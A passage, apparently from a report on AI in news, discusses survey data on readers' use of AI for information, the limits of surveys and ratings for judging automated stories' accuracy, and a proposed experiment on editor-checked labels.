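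Convenience can also outweigh a preference for human control. In 2026, 38% of people across the nine countries had used AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025, when the survey covered six countries. When asked why they use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% chose more reliable information. This conflicts less than it may seem with wanting human control of news. Only 9% in the six core countries used AI for news, fewer than the 12% who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. And a person who asks a chatbot a question has chosen to take the risk of error, whereas a newspaper reader expects the paper to have dealt with it.

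A publisher that looked only at the surveys might keep AI out of work where readers would be happy with the result. If it looked only at ratings of finished items, it might automate any work where readers didn't notice the AI, and lose their trust when they found out. The second mistake is probably harder to undo, since a publisher that has held back can still introduce a tool later.

Neither kind of evidence is much help in judging accuracy. The story that reported a $12 million loss as a profit would read just as smoothly as a correct one, and most readers of Ars Technica could not have known that some of the quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh were false. High ratings for an automated story may therefore mean only that its errors are hard to see. Labeling a story as checked by an editor could make this worse if readers trust the label and stop looking for mistakes.

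An experiment could test whether telling readers that an editor has checked an AI-written article helps them judge its accuracy. Researchers would show readers the same article with no label, with a plain AI label, or with a note that a named editor had checked it. Half the copies in each group would contain a planted error, such as a figure that contradicts the linked source. The researchers would record how much readers liked and trusted the article, whether they opened the source and whether they found the error, and would tell everyone afterwards what was wrong. If the editor's note raised trust equally for the correct and the faulty copies, it would be reassuring readers without helping them tell the two apart.
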